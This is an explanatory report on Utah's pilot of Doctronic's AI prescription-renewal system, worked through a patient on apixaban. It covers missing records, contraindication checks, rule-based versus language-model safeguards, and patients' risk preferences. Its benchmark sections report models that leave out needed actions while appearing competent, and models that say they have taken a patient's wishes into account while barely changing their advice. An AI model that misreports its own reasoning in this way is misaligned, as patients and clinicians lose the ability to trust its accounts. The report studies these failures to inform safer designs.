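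Storing the patient's record also solves only part of the problem. In the hospital-record tests by Ding and colleagues described earlier, models that had recognised a piece of evidence usually failed to produce the judgement or action that should have followed, and a perfect patient state would not have corrected that. TrustEHRAgent, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues describe, estimates its confidence in an answer and declines to give one when it is uncertain, which is a sensible response to a missing creatinine result. But for the few facts that decide whether apixaban is safe, a fixed rule that stops the renewal when the result is missing or overdue is easier to test than a model's estimate of its own confidence.

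### What Utah's system cannot see

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up the problem of missing facts in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, four months after the pilot became public. The office considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's electronic health record from an ordinary provider before renewing a prescription. It calls the health record a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data a fill record. The table lists the main differences the office describes between them, with some of their consequences.

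| What the decision may depend on | Electronic health record | Dispensing record |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Creatinine results and their trend | No results |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | Readings over time | No readings |
| A new diagnosis | An entry in the problem list | At most, a new drug that hints at it |
| A bad reaction to a medicine | A description, even after a single dose | At most, a prescription the patient did not refill |
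| A hospital's decision to stop a medicine | A discharge summary | The old prescription may still look active |
| A clinician's plans and concerns | Notes on monitoring or missed doses | Dates of fills |

A health record may lack some of these entries, but the dispensing record was not designed to hold them. For the woman on apixaban, the most dangerous omission is a decision to stop the drug. Doctronic's check for a newer prescription can reveal a changed dose, but if a hospital stops the drug after a bleed, there may be no newer prescription. The system would then depend on her to report the change, and she may have left hospital confused about which tablets to take.

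### The comparison with ordinary care

The office argues against requiring the full record mainly on the grounds that many renewals already happen without it. Emergency doctors often work from Surescripts or the patient's own account. Telehealth companies renew long-term medicines for people their clinicians have never met. In primary care, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little review of recent results. By 2021, about 96% of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records, but those records often do not reach other providers.

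Emergency refills by pharmacists are the closest legal precedent. Most states let pharmacists supply a limited amount of a long-term medicine when they cannot reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine that the patient is using and that is on file at the pharmacy. The refill can cover 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed. The office concludes that requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record would hold it to a standard that several established channels do not meet.

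This is a fair objection to comparing the pilot with an ideal doctor. If the patient's realistic alternative is a telehealth clinician who also lacks her record, Doctronic may leave her no worse off, and it might even ask more questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, mentions anecdotal reports of more thorough history-taking, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

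The comparison is weaker for a series of renewals. An emergency refill keeps a patient supplied until she can reach her prescriber, but Doctronic's renewals can take the prescriber's place several times in a row. The covering clinician in primary care can usually open the patient's record if something looks odd, though many don't. The office also concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal are limited, so it is unclear how low the ordinary standard is.

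The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls the comparison with emergency doctors and local pharmacists "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model", because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, while a text conversation with an AI system provides neither safeguard. The office adds that missing information generally matters most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers. Whether a dose is still right depends on what has happened to the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood since the last decision. The office judges that neither one Surescripts query nor one conversation with the system reliably captures those changes.

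### Three options and a recommendation

The office set out three options. Under option A, Doctronic could issue a renewal only if it retrieved the patient's record through a recognised exchange network, or if she accepted a free telehealth appointment on her first or second visit to the platform. Doctronic would then keep a health record for her. Under option B, the system would have to recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment, but she could decline and still get her renewal. The system would record her reason for declining, such as privacy or having no previous provider. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

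The office recommended option B. It argued against option A partly on the grounds that between 9.7% and 25% of US adults, depending on the survey, and 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These figures overstate how many people option A would exclude, because a patient with no previous provider could still qualify by accepting the free appointment. Option A would exclude only people who could not or would not attend that appointment and whose records Doctronic could not retrieve. The memorandum gives no estimate of their number.

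The office also argues that option A would add little safety because the list of approved medicines already excludes those for which a full record matters most. That is true of warfarin, but the memorandum's own examples undercut the general claim. The office says creatinine is relevant for metformin and liver tests are relevant for statins, yet the list in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic includes metformin and several statins. The list also includes apixaban, for which the office proposes extra safeguards later in the memorandum, including current laboratory values on file before each release. That condition would be unnecessary if the list had already removed the need for such results.

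The office's appeal to physician review has a similar weakness, because the agreement does not require the reviewing physician to consult the patient's outside record. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary and the dispensing record lacks the same information the system lacks. Option B also contains no stricter rule for the later phases, when prior review ends.

The office adds that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Unnecessary barriers to renewal could contribute to some of these deaths, but people also stop taking medicines for other reasons, including cost, side effects and forgetting. The memorandum does not estimate how many deaths easier renewals could prevent.

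Option B would produce useful data on why patients decline to share their records, but not on how often the missing record leads to a wrong renewal. Doctronic could measure this among patients who consent by having the system decide without the full record, then again with it. If the second decision differed in 1 case in 1,000, option B would look reasonable, while a difference in 1 case in 20 would be a strong argument for option A. Patients who decline might differ from those who consent, but the result would still be better evidence than the memorandum offers.

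Both options cover access to the record on the first or second visit, but neither sets how often Doctronic must retrieve it again, and this flaw matters more with each renewal. A patient's one-time consent doesn't keep a creatinine result fetched in March current in December. The free appointment provides a new result only if the clinician orders a test.

The pharmacist rule suggests a compromise. The system could issue one 30-day supply without the record, then require a current record or a clinician's assessment before the next renewal. The first supply would protect a patient who is about to run out. For apixaban, this compromise would be safer than option B and would not leave her suddenly untreated.

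### Whether Utah adopted the condition

No published document confirms that option B took effect. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the medical board, lists "Improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among enhancements to the pilot but gives no details. The Utah Medical Board's minutes for 21 May record that Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, reviewed changes to the pilots, but the minutes don't describe those changes.

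The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists changes to Doctronic's contract, including new criteria for moving to the second phase and the removal of two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, but no condition on health records. The page is undated but probably later than the memorandum, which had only proposed removing flecainide. In July, the Associated Press still described a chatbot that asks patients about their history and checks a national pharmacy database.

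Most likely, the condition was not yet in the contract when the office wrote that page. It could instead be in an amendment to Doctronic's operating plan, which the director can change in writing. Anyone assessing the pilot should ask for any such amendment and for the share of renewals in which the system had a health record.

### What the next clinician can see

The patient's other clinicians also need information from Doctronic. Utah's telehealth law normally requires a provider to create and keep medical records and make them available to the patient, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempted Doctronic's system from that duty. Under its plan, the company still promises to log every decision point and may keep patient data needed for continuity of care and quality checks. Privacy law continues to apply and may entitle the patient to a copy of what the company holds,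 but the telehealth law no longer guarantees her a record to take to her next appointment.

Her own doctor may not know about the renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the company does not alert primary care providers and leaves it to patients to tell them. The renewal does reach Surescripts, so a clinician whose record system is connected can find it there. Like any dispensing record, that entry can show that she received apixaban 5 mg, but not what she said about her nosebleeds or that her creatinine result was overdue.

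Suppose she falls and hits her head, and an emergency doctor looks her up. The dispensing record shows that she takes a blood thinner, which is vital for the doctor to know. But it also shows regular renewals, which can lead her other clinicians to miss the same information that Doctronic lacks. The emergency doctor might wrongly infer from the renewals that someone has been monitoring her kidneys, and her cardiologist could make the same mistake and put off a blood test.

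Doctronic could largely fix this by sending the original prescriber a short note after each renewal, if the patient agrees. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the service already gets the prescriber's details when it verifies a prescription, and it can give them to a pharmacist on request. The note would need to list the dose, the facts behind the decision with their dates, and anything the system could not establish. For this patient, the most useful information would be that her last creatinine result dates from 10 March and that nobody has repeated the test.

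## Checking contraindications before every action

A complete and current record helps the woman on apixaban only if the system checks the drug and dose against it before renewing the prescription. Some facts in the record rule out renewal, some require a judgement, and some matter only from a certain date.

### When a contraindication applies

A severe allergic reaction to apixaban and active serious bleeding are both absolute contraindications, so either one rules out renewing it, whatever the benefit. Taking ibuprofen is a relative contraindication. It makes bleeding more likely because it irritates the stomach and weakens clotting, but a doctor might still accept three days of it for a patient with no good alternative. Software can detect the combination once it has a record of the ibuprofen, but whether to accept it depends on how much the patient takes, why, and what else would help.

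Either kind can also be time-dependent, applying only from or until a certain date. Itraconazole, an antifungal drug, raises the level of apixaban in the blood, but this effect ends soon after the course does. Other dates, such as an 80th birthday, are known years ahead.

A contraindication can also concern the dose and not the drug. On the US label, the usual dose of apixaban in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily. It falls to 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three criteria, which can be written as a count:

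N = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL]

Each bracket is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the lower dose applies when N is 2 or 3. On 13 November 2026 the woman is 79, she weighs 58 kg and her latest creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, so N is 1 and 5 mg is correct. The next day she turns 80, so N becomes 2 and 5 mg is too much.

Her birthday also changes which missing fact matters most for the dose. At 79, a creatinine of 1.5 or more would bring N to 2, so an overdue kidney test leaves the dose uncertain. At 80, her age and recorded weight already bring N to 2, so the creatinine cannot change the dose, although her doctors still need the test for other reasons. The dose now depends on whether her recorded weight is still accurate. If she has gained 3 kg since her last weighing, N is still 1 and 5 mg is still right.

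### Checking at planning and again at execution

Suppose the system renewed her apixaban for 30 days in September and again in October, so she takes her last tablets on 13 November. It starts the next renewal on Tuesday 10 November. She says she takes no painkillers, and N is 1, so the system prepares a prescription for 5 mg. On Thursday she hurts her knee and buys ibuprofen. A doctor approves the renewal on Saturday, her birthday, after reading Tuesday's summary. The renewal passed every check on Tuesday, but the ibuprofen and her new age each make it wrong by Saturday.

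Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts. The system therefore has to reload her record and repeat the check just before sending. That would catch her birthday, but no database will show the ibuprofen, so the system also has to ask her again whether she has started any medicine since Tuesday, including anything bought without a prescription.

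The earlier check is still necessary because it leaves time to act. If the system first detects on Saturday that she needs a different dose, she will have no tablets while a clinician deals with it. A planning check that covered the whole supply period would have caught the birthday on Tuesday, but not the ibuprofen.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a general survey of agent safety, likewise puts separate controls at the two stages. The system checks its plan against fixed constraints, and permission gates then check each use of a tool. Passing the first check should let the system prepare a renewal but not send it.

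### What Doctronic's eight checks would catch

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires its system to run eight checks after verifying the patient's identity and prescription. The table applies these checks to the woman on 14 November.

| Check | What the system must establish | Result for her |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Exact name, dose, frequency and route | Passes, because the bottle and the dispensing record both show 5 mg |
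| Indication | The condition the drug treats | Passes |
| Efficacy | Whether the drug still works | Passes, though she cannot feel whether apixaban is working |
| Safety | New side effects or changes in response | Passes unless she is already bleeding |
| Interactions | Conflicts with all current medicines and supplements | Catches the ibuprofen if she mentions it |
| Clinical status | Changes in long-term conditions, new medical events and completion of laboratory tests | May reveal the knee injury or the overdue kidney test |
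| Allergies | Current allergies and new sensitivities | Passes |
| Symptoms | Symptoms related to the drug or the condition | Passes unless she is already bleeding |

The interaction check is most likely to catch the ibuprofen. None of the eight checks is designed to account for her birthday, and the medication check could even give false reassurance because it confirms that the new prescription matches the old one.

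Only the general instruction to follow clinical guidelines might catch the wrong dose. The agreement does not specify whether a fixed rule, a drug database or a language model applies those guidelines. An assessor should ask which one is used, because the three fail in different ways.

### Fixed rules and ignored alerts

A fixed rule such as the count N always gives the same answer for the same inputs, regardless of what else is in the conversation. An evaluator can test it at its boundaries, for example with a patient one day short of turning 80 or one who weighs 60.1 kg.

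A rule can use only the facts it receives, in the form it expects. If the patient says she is taking Advil, a rule that looks for "ibuprofen" misses it unless someone has listed the brand names, and "something for my knee" matches nothing. Units can also cause errors. Her creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL is 97 µmol/L, the unit many laboratories outside the United States use. At age 79, she would wrongly be given the lower dose if a rule compared 97 with the threshold of 1.5 mg/dL, and she would be less protected against a stroke. Another rule could reject 97 mg/dL as impossible, but only if someone had anticipated the error and written that rule.

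Rules can also stop too many renewals. If ten independent rules each wrongly stop 5% of safe renewals, together they stop about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Clinicians who face too many warnings learn to dismiss them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

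Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. Kidney alerts were a worrying exception. Clinicians overrode 78% of them, and the researchers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate, which means that most of the dismissed alerts were correct.

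These figures are a strong argument against showing a rule's result as a warning that a busy person can dismiss. They are a weaker argument against a rule that blocks software from sending a prescription, because repeated stops don't make the software more likely to ignore the rule. But each stopped renewal goes to a clinician, who may start approving renewals without much thought if most of the stops are needless.

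### Language models and harm from omissions

A language model handles ordinary speech better. It can recognise Advil as ibuprofen, ask a patient how many tablets she takes and detect that she seems confused about her medicines. It can also leave out something important, and its answer may still look competent.

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which the team has since expanded. The benchmark draws on 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties and altered details to protect patients' privacy. They also made ten variants of each case that changed the description but not the right advice.

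For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefit outweighed its harm. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as a harm of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

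The main analysis covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The clinical tools outperformed the general models. Every model did worse on the variants, even though the right advice had not changed.

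The share of omissions partly reflects the scoring. Wu and colleagues used language models to grade the answers, and the grader often counted advice as missing when an answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might well supply. The researchers also warn that their figures are not rates of harm in real patients. The cases were harder than most renewals because they had led a doctor to consult a specialist. They were easier in one way, because the team added missing details, whereas a renewal system has to find out for itself that the patient takes ibuprofen.

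Despite these reservations, the result matters for the design of a renewal system. A filter that checks a model's output for dangerous statements will not flag "renewal appropriate", even if the model never asked about painkillers. In an open consultation, the model must decide which points to raise, but the essential points for an apixaban renewal are few and known in advance, so ordinary software can halt the process until each one has an answer.

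Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. If they had included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the model's. The trial scored written plans, not patient care, but it gives little reason to assume that a doctor will add whatever a model leaves out.

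A second model sometimes helps too. Teams of models did better than a single model when a strong model gave the final review, and review by a model from a different developer worked better than self-review, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. But a second model can't detect that a patient takes ibuprofen if nobody has asked.

*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In nine scenarios about harm reduction, GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 0.8 to 4.0, while Opus stayed between 0 and 1.0. Many of these scores rest on a single answer, but the spread suggests that a model's average score is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular subject, such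 as blood thinners.

None of these figures measures how often a model misses a drug interaction. NOHARM groups its actions into categories such as diagnosis, medication and counselling, with no separate category for interactions. A developer would have to test this directly, for instance with several hundred simulated patients on apixaban who mention ibuprofen by brand name, in passing or only when asked. This interaction is well known and almost certainly appears in models' training data, so a miss seems more likely to happen because the system didn't ask about other medicines or didn't pass the answer on to a later step.

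### A model whose proposals must pass fixed rules

A system can combine the two approaches. The language model interviews the patient, fills in fields and proposes an action. A separate program then applies the rules to those fields, and only that program can send a prescription. The model can add reasons to stop but cannot remove any. On 14 November, the model would record "Advil" as ibuprofen, and the interaction rule would stop the renewal. The count N would also stop it, whatever the model had concluded about the dose.

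Some indirect evidence supports dividing the work this way. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different language models, acting as judges, barely agreed on absolute scores (0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The grader in NOHARM, also built from language models, only had to match answers to lists of actions that physicians had already rated. On a different measure of agreement, it reached 0.80 with physicians, slightly above the 0.78 that physicians reached with one another. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but models may be more dependable when experts have fixed the criteria in advance. This is relevant to Doctronic, whose plan includes a language model that reviews every patient conversation for safety.

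The combined design still depends on the fields being right. If the woman mentions Advil and the model records "no painkillers", the rules will let the renewal through. Ordinary software should therefore ask about the few facts that can make apixaban dangerous, using fixed wording that lists common brand names, and store her answers without passing them through the model. An empty field should stop the renewal. This makes the process longer for her and sends more cases to clinicians, which is reasonable given apixaban's risks.

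### Utah's late safeguards for particular drugs

In its May memorandum on health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also proposed stricter terms for several drugs on Doctronic's list. The office wanted Doctronic to document that the following safeguards were in place.

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | Remove it from the list and, on the same reasoning, other drugs of its class |
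| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Before every renewal, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the skull, newly started aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Send any "yes" to a physician |
| The same three drugs | Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require current laboratory values before each release, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that |
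| Corticosteroids (steroids that reduce inflammation), such as methylprednisolone and prednisone | Ban autonomous renewal of short courses with falling doses. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the body's own steroid production |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a basic metabolic panel (a blood test of salts, sugar and kidney function) within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

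The screening questions would help the woman on apixaban, because the system would ask directly about drugs such as ibuprofen instead of relying on her to list everything she takes. But the question covers only painkillers she has started recently, so a patient who had taken ibuprofen for years could truthfully answer no.

The proposal handles her birthday less well. The physician at the day-90 visit would reassess her kidney function and whether she still needs the drug, but the office does not mention age or weight. A careful physician would probably notice that she had turned 80, but if her birthday fell the day after a half-yearly review, she could take the wrong dose for nearly six months. The count N would detect the change on her birthday.

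The office proposed these safeguards only after the launch, although the risks were already known. Bleeding is the main danger of any blood thinner, and the US label for flecainide carries a prominent warning about deaths among patients who had previously had a heart attack. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the company's clinical team drew up the drug list, independent pharmacists reviewed it and the state approved it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that several Utah-licensed clinical experts also recommended removing further drugs before launch, and that Doctronic removed them.

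Yet the office says the concerns behind its May proposals came from public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Some medical board members had questioned specific drugs on the list at a March meeting, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Either the earlier reviewers missed these risks or they thought the general checks and a physician's approval would contain them. The state's reply to the board did not include the reviewers' overall conclusions.

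The way Doctronic chose the drugs may explain the gap. It proposed covering the most commonly prescribed medicines in Utah, except for certain categories such as controlled substances. This left in apixaban, a blood thinner that is commonly prescribed but can be dangerous. In the state's defence, a physician was approving every renewal at that stage, and one purpose of a pilot is to find such gaps. The original list was defensible under those conditions, but it was not ready for a stage in which the system would issue blood thinners before any physician had reviewed the prescription.

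The proposals also follow the complaints too closely. The signed list includes ticagrelor, which reduces clotting in much the same way as clopidogrel, but the office does not name it among the drugs that need questions about bleeding. The office also proposes a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for furosemide or hydrochlorothiazide, two other diuretics on the list that can disturb the body's salts. Rules for every drug that impairs clotting and every diuretic would close these gaps and cover any similar drug Doctronic added later.

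Utah adopted at least one of the proposals when it removed flecainide. It also removed butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in headache tablets. HealthDay (2026) reported in November that the state had dropped two drugs but mentioned no new questions or laboratory requirements, so it is unclear whether Doctronic's system now screens apixaban patients for bleeding or requires a current kidney result. An assessor with access to the system could find out with two simulated patients, one who started ibuprofen yesterday and one who weighs 58 kg and turns 80 tomorrow.

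## Recording how much risk the patient accepts and applying it

Ibuprofen makes apixaban, a blood thinner, more dangerous for the woman in this example. Whether she should keep taking apixaban also depends on her risk tolerance, which in this case means how bad she considers a bleed compared with a stroke. Two patients with the same age, weight, kidney function and medicines can reasonably choose differently.

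### Whose trade-off the system applies

A patient's risk tolerance covers the harms that correct treatment can cause. The institution has to set a separate limit on how often the software may accept a case it should have escalated or refused. A patient who would risk several bleeds to avoid one stroke has not agreed to more software errors, so the institution cannot use her answer to loosen that limit.

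Guidelines and models also contain trade-offs, which are harder to see. *Estimating the Stroke Risk Threshold for Initiating Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulation* calculates a single tipping point for the class of drugs that includes apixaban, with treatment worthwhile once the untreated risk of stroke exceeds 0.65% a year. The calculation uses quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, so the result depends on how much a stroke or a bleed is assumed to reduce quality of life. A patient who dreads bleeding more than assumed has a higher tipping point.

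The method of setting a threshold matters too. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* compared five approaches to deciding which hospital patients should receive drugs to prevent clots. Their thresholds differed more than tenfold, and the share of patients labelled high risk differed more than thirtyfold.

Software that decides repeatedly can apply one of these thresholds to every patient without anyone choosing it for that patient. Suppose a guideline committee picks weights that suit an average patient, a developer copies the resulting threshold, and a hospital buys the product. The system then applies the committee's weights to this woman every 90 days, though nobody has asked her what she wants. If she saw several doctors over those years, one of them might ask. A system with no explicit threshold has the same problem. If it renews a prescription whenever no safety rule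 stops it, it treats every patient as willing to accept whatever risk of bleeding the rules allow. None of the eight checks in Doctronic's agreement covers how the patient compares the two harms.

### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer set out the standard way to calculate such a tipping point in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They wanted to know how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so treatment is worthwhile when

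p > H / (H + B).

If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 20%. Pauker and Kassirer also derived two thresholds for deciding whether to test first. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one.

This formula doesn't fit the apixaban decision well, because the woman certainly has atrial fibrillation. The uncertainty is about whether she will have a stroke. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, therefore set the probability of disease to 1 and calculate a threshold for the untreated risk of the event itself:

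threshold = (relative value of harm × harm from treatment) / relative risk reduction.

The relative value of harm is how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm compared with the event it prevents. In an invented example, 5 in 100 patients like her would have a stroke each year without apixaban. The drug prevents 65% of those strokes and causes 1.5 major bleeds per 100 patients. If she considers a bleed exactly as bad as a stroke, the threshold is 1.5 / 0.65, or about 2.3 strokes per 100. Her risk of 5 per 100 is above that, so the drug is worth taking.

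### The trade-off for this patient

Counts are easier to discuss with her. For every 100 patients treated for a year, apixaban prevents 65% of 5 strokes, or 3.25, and causes 1.5 major bleeds. If she considers w bleeds as bad as one stroke, apixaban is worth taking when 3.25 × w is greater than 1.5, so w must exceed 0.46.

Then she falls and starts taking ibuprofen for her knee. If this raises the number of bleeds to 4 and leaves the number of strokes prevented unchanged, w must exceed 4 / 3.25, or 1.23.

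| Bleeds she considers as bad as one stroke (w) | Worth taking at 1.5 bleeds? | Worth taking at 4 bleeds? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | No |
| 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 2.0 | Yes | Yes |

The decision changes only for patients whose w lies between 0.46 and 1.23. Someone who fears a stroke twice as much as a bleed should stay on apixaban in both cases, although the fall still needs a medical assessment.

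Even for a patient whose decision changes, stopping apixaban may be the wrong response. Stopping the ibuprofen is usually easier. If that reduced the number of bleeds to 2, w would need to exceed only 0.62, and a patient with w = 1 would again be better off taking apixaban. The figures are also annual rates, so three days of ibuprofen would add much less risk than a year of it.

Using a single w is a serious simplification because it treats all major bleeds as equally bad. A bleed in the brain can disable her as badly as a stroke. If one of the 4 bleeds were in the brain and she counted it as a stroke, the drug's net benefit would fall to 2.25 strokes prevented against 3 other bleeds, and w would have to exceed 1.33.

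### What patients and physicians accept

Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 61 patients and 63 physicians in Nova Scotia. The patients were at high risk of atrial fibrillation but had not developed it, so they had no earlier treatment decision to defend. The interviewers told both groups that, of 100 untreated people, 12 would have a stroke and 3 would have a severe bleed over two years.

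In one scenario, warfarin reduced strokes from 12 to 4. The interviewer alternated between high and low numbers of extra bleeds until it was clear how many the person would accept. Patients accepted 17.4 extra bleeds on average and physicians 10.3. Dividing these averages by the 8 strokes prevented gives a w of about 2.2 for patients and 1.3 for physicians. The patients' true average was probably higher, because 57% accepted 22 extra bleeds, the largest number offered.

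Another scenario fixed the harm at 2 extra bleeds and asked how many strokes warfarin would have to prevent. Patients required 1.8 on average and physicians 2.5, which implies a w of only 1.1 for patients and 0.8 for physicians. In the example above, with 4 bleeds, the averages from the first scenario would favour continuing apixaban and those from the second would favour stopping it, although the same people answered both. Part of the gap may come from the cost and inconvenience of warfarin, which participants also had to weigh and which don't shrink when the drug prevents fewer strokes. A few patients who required a larger benefit also lowered the patients' average w in the second scenario. Most patients (74%) would have taken warfarin to prevent a single stroke, while 38% of physicians would have recommended it.

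Individual answers varied far more than the two groups' averages did. Tom Fahey's commentary, published with the study, reports that the number of extra bleeds people would accept ranged from 1 to 22 among both patients and physicians. No single default could suit everyone in either group. Fahey also cautions that different interviewers questioned the two groups and that the patients had never had a stroke or a bleed on treatment.

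A Japanese study found the same broad result as the Canadian work, using a different method. In *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, 152 patients and 164 physicians chose between hypothetical treatments. The patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times as much weight as a major bleed outside the skull, and the physicians' preferences again differed from theirs.

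### The argument for value flexibility

If patients differ this much, a system that ranks treatments by one fixed goal will give some of them the wrong advice. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) makes this argument about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived without disease. McDougall argues that a patient's wishes should shape the ranking from the start, even though a doctor could still discuss them after seeing the list. Otherwise, hidden value judgements could bring back paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role. She wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals, and thinks they could prompt doctors to have conversations they often skip.

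Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall confuses AI in general with machine learning, overlooks how large datasets could make treatment more personal, and fails to separate advice from decisions. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) later revisited the exchange. Di Nucci's point about advice defends Watson well, because a doctor and patient can reject a ranking. It does not defend a system that issues renewals itself, because no conversation takes place between its advice and the decision. More data could improve the estimate of this woman's bleeding risk but would not show how much she minds a bleed.

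Knowing a system's goal is also not enough to tell whether its advice suits the patient. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of a woman who wants to live to see her granddaughter born. A model trained to maximise life-years might still recommend palliative care because it estimates that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. The advice might be right for her, but she cannot judge that without knowing the reasons for it.

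A renewal system should therefore show the strokes prevented, the bleeds caused and the patient's w as separate figures. If a doctor disagrees with the result, people can then tell whether the doctor disputes the facts or how they are weighed. *Owning Decisions* treats this distinction as important for responsibility. The doctor can correct a wrong estimate of bleeding risk, but the patient decides the weight.

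### Do language models follow the patient's preference?

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, presented 12 models and 25 US physicians with 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. But when the researchers put the same case to a model ten times, it typically gave the same recommendation at least nine times, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

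The researchers inferred from these choices how much weight each decision-maker gave to autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually encounters only the model her provider has installed. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture.

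Each physician answered each case only once, so the comparison cannot show that a single physician would be less consistent than a model. Consistency is not harmful in itself, but it becomes dangerous when thousands of patients get advice from the same model and that model strongly favors some values over others. The estimated weights are also uncertain. When other physicians re-annotated the values at stake in each case, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models.

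*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested more directly whether models act on a stated preference. Basu gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, added patient preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, and had each model rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive its recommendation was. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the models' ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. When a preference implied more or less aggressive care, the rating moved in that direction 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

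This was a small pilot with one run per condition, and the models supplied the ratings themselves. It also had no standard for how far a recommendation should move. In the apixaban example at 1.5 bleeds, for instance, changing w from 1 to 3 should not change the recommendation. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's statement "I have taken your wishes into account" as evidence that it did so. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not make it more responsive. Having it score each option against those values helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

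Both studies supplied the patient's wishes, so neither tested whether models can infer an unstated preference. Assigning a second model to speak for the patient is not a dependable remedy either. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) examined clinic scheduling, not treatment, and found that discussion between agents representing different stakeholders could erase or reverse the differences between them. The safer design is to have ordinary software compare the patient's recorded w with the current risks. A language model can explain the figures to her, but it shouldn't make the comparison.

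### Asking, recording and asking again

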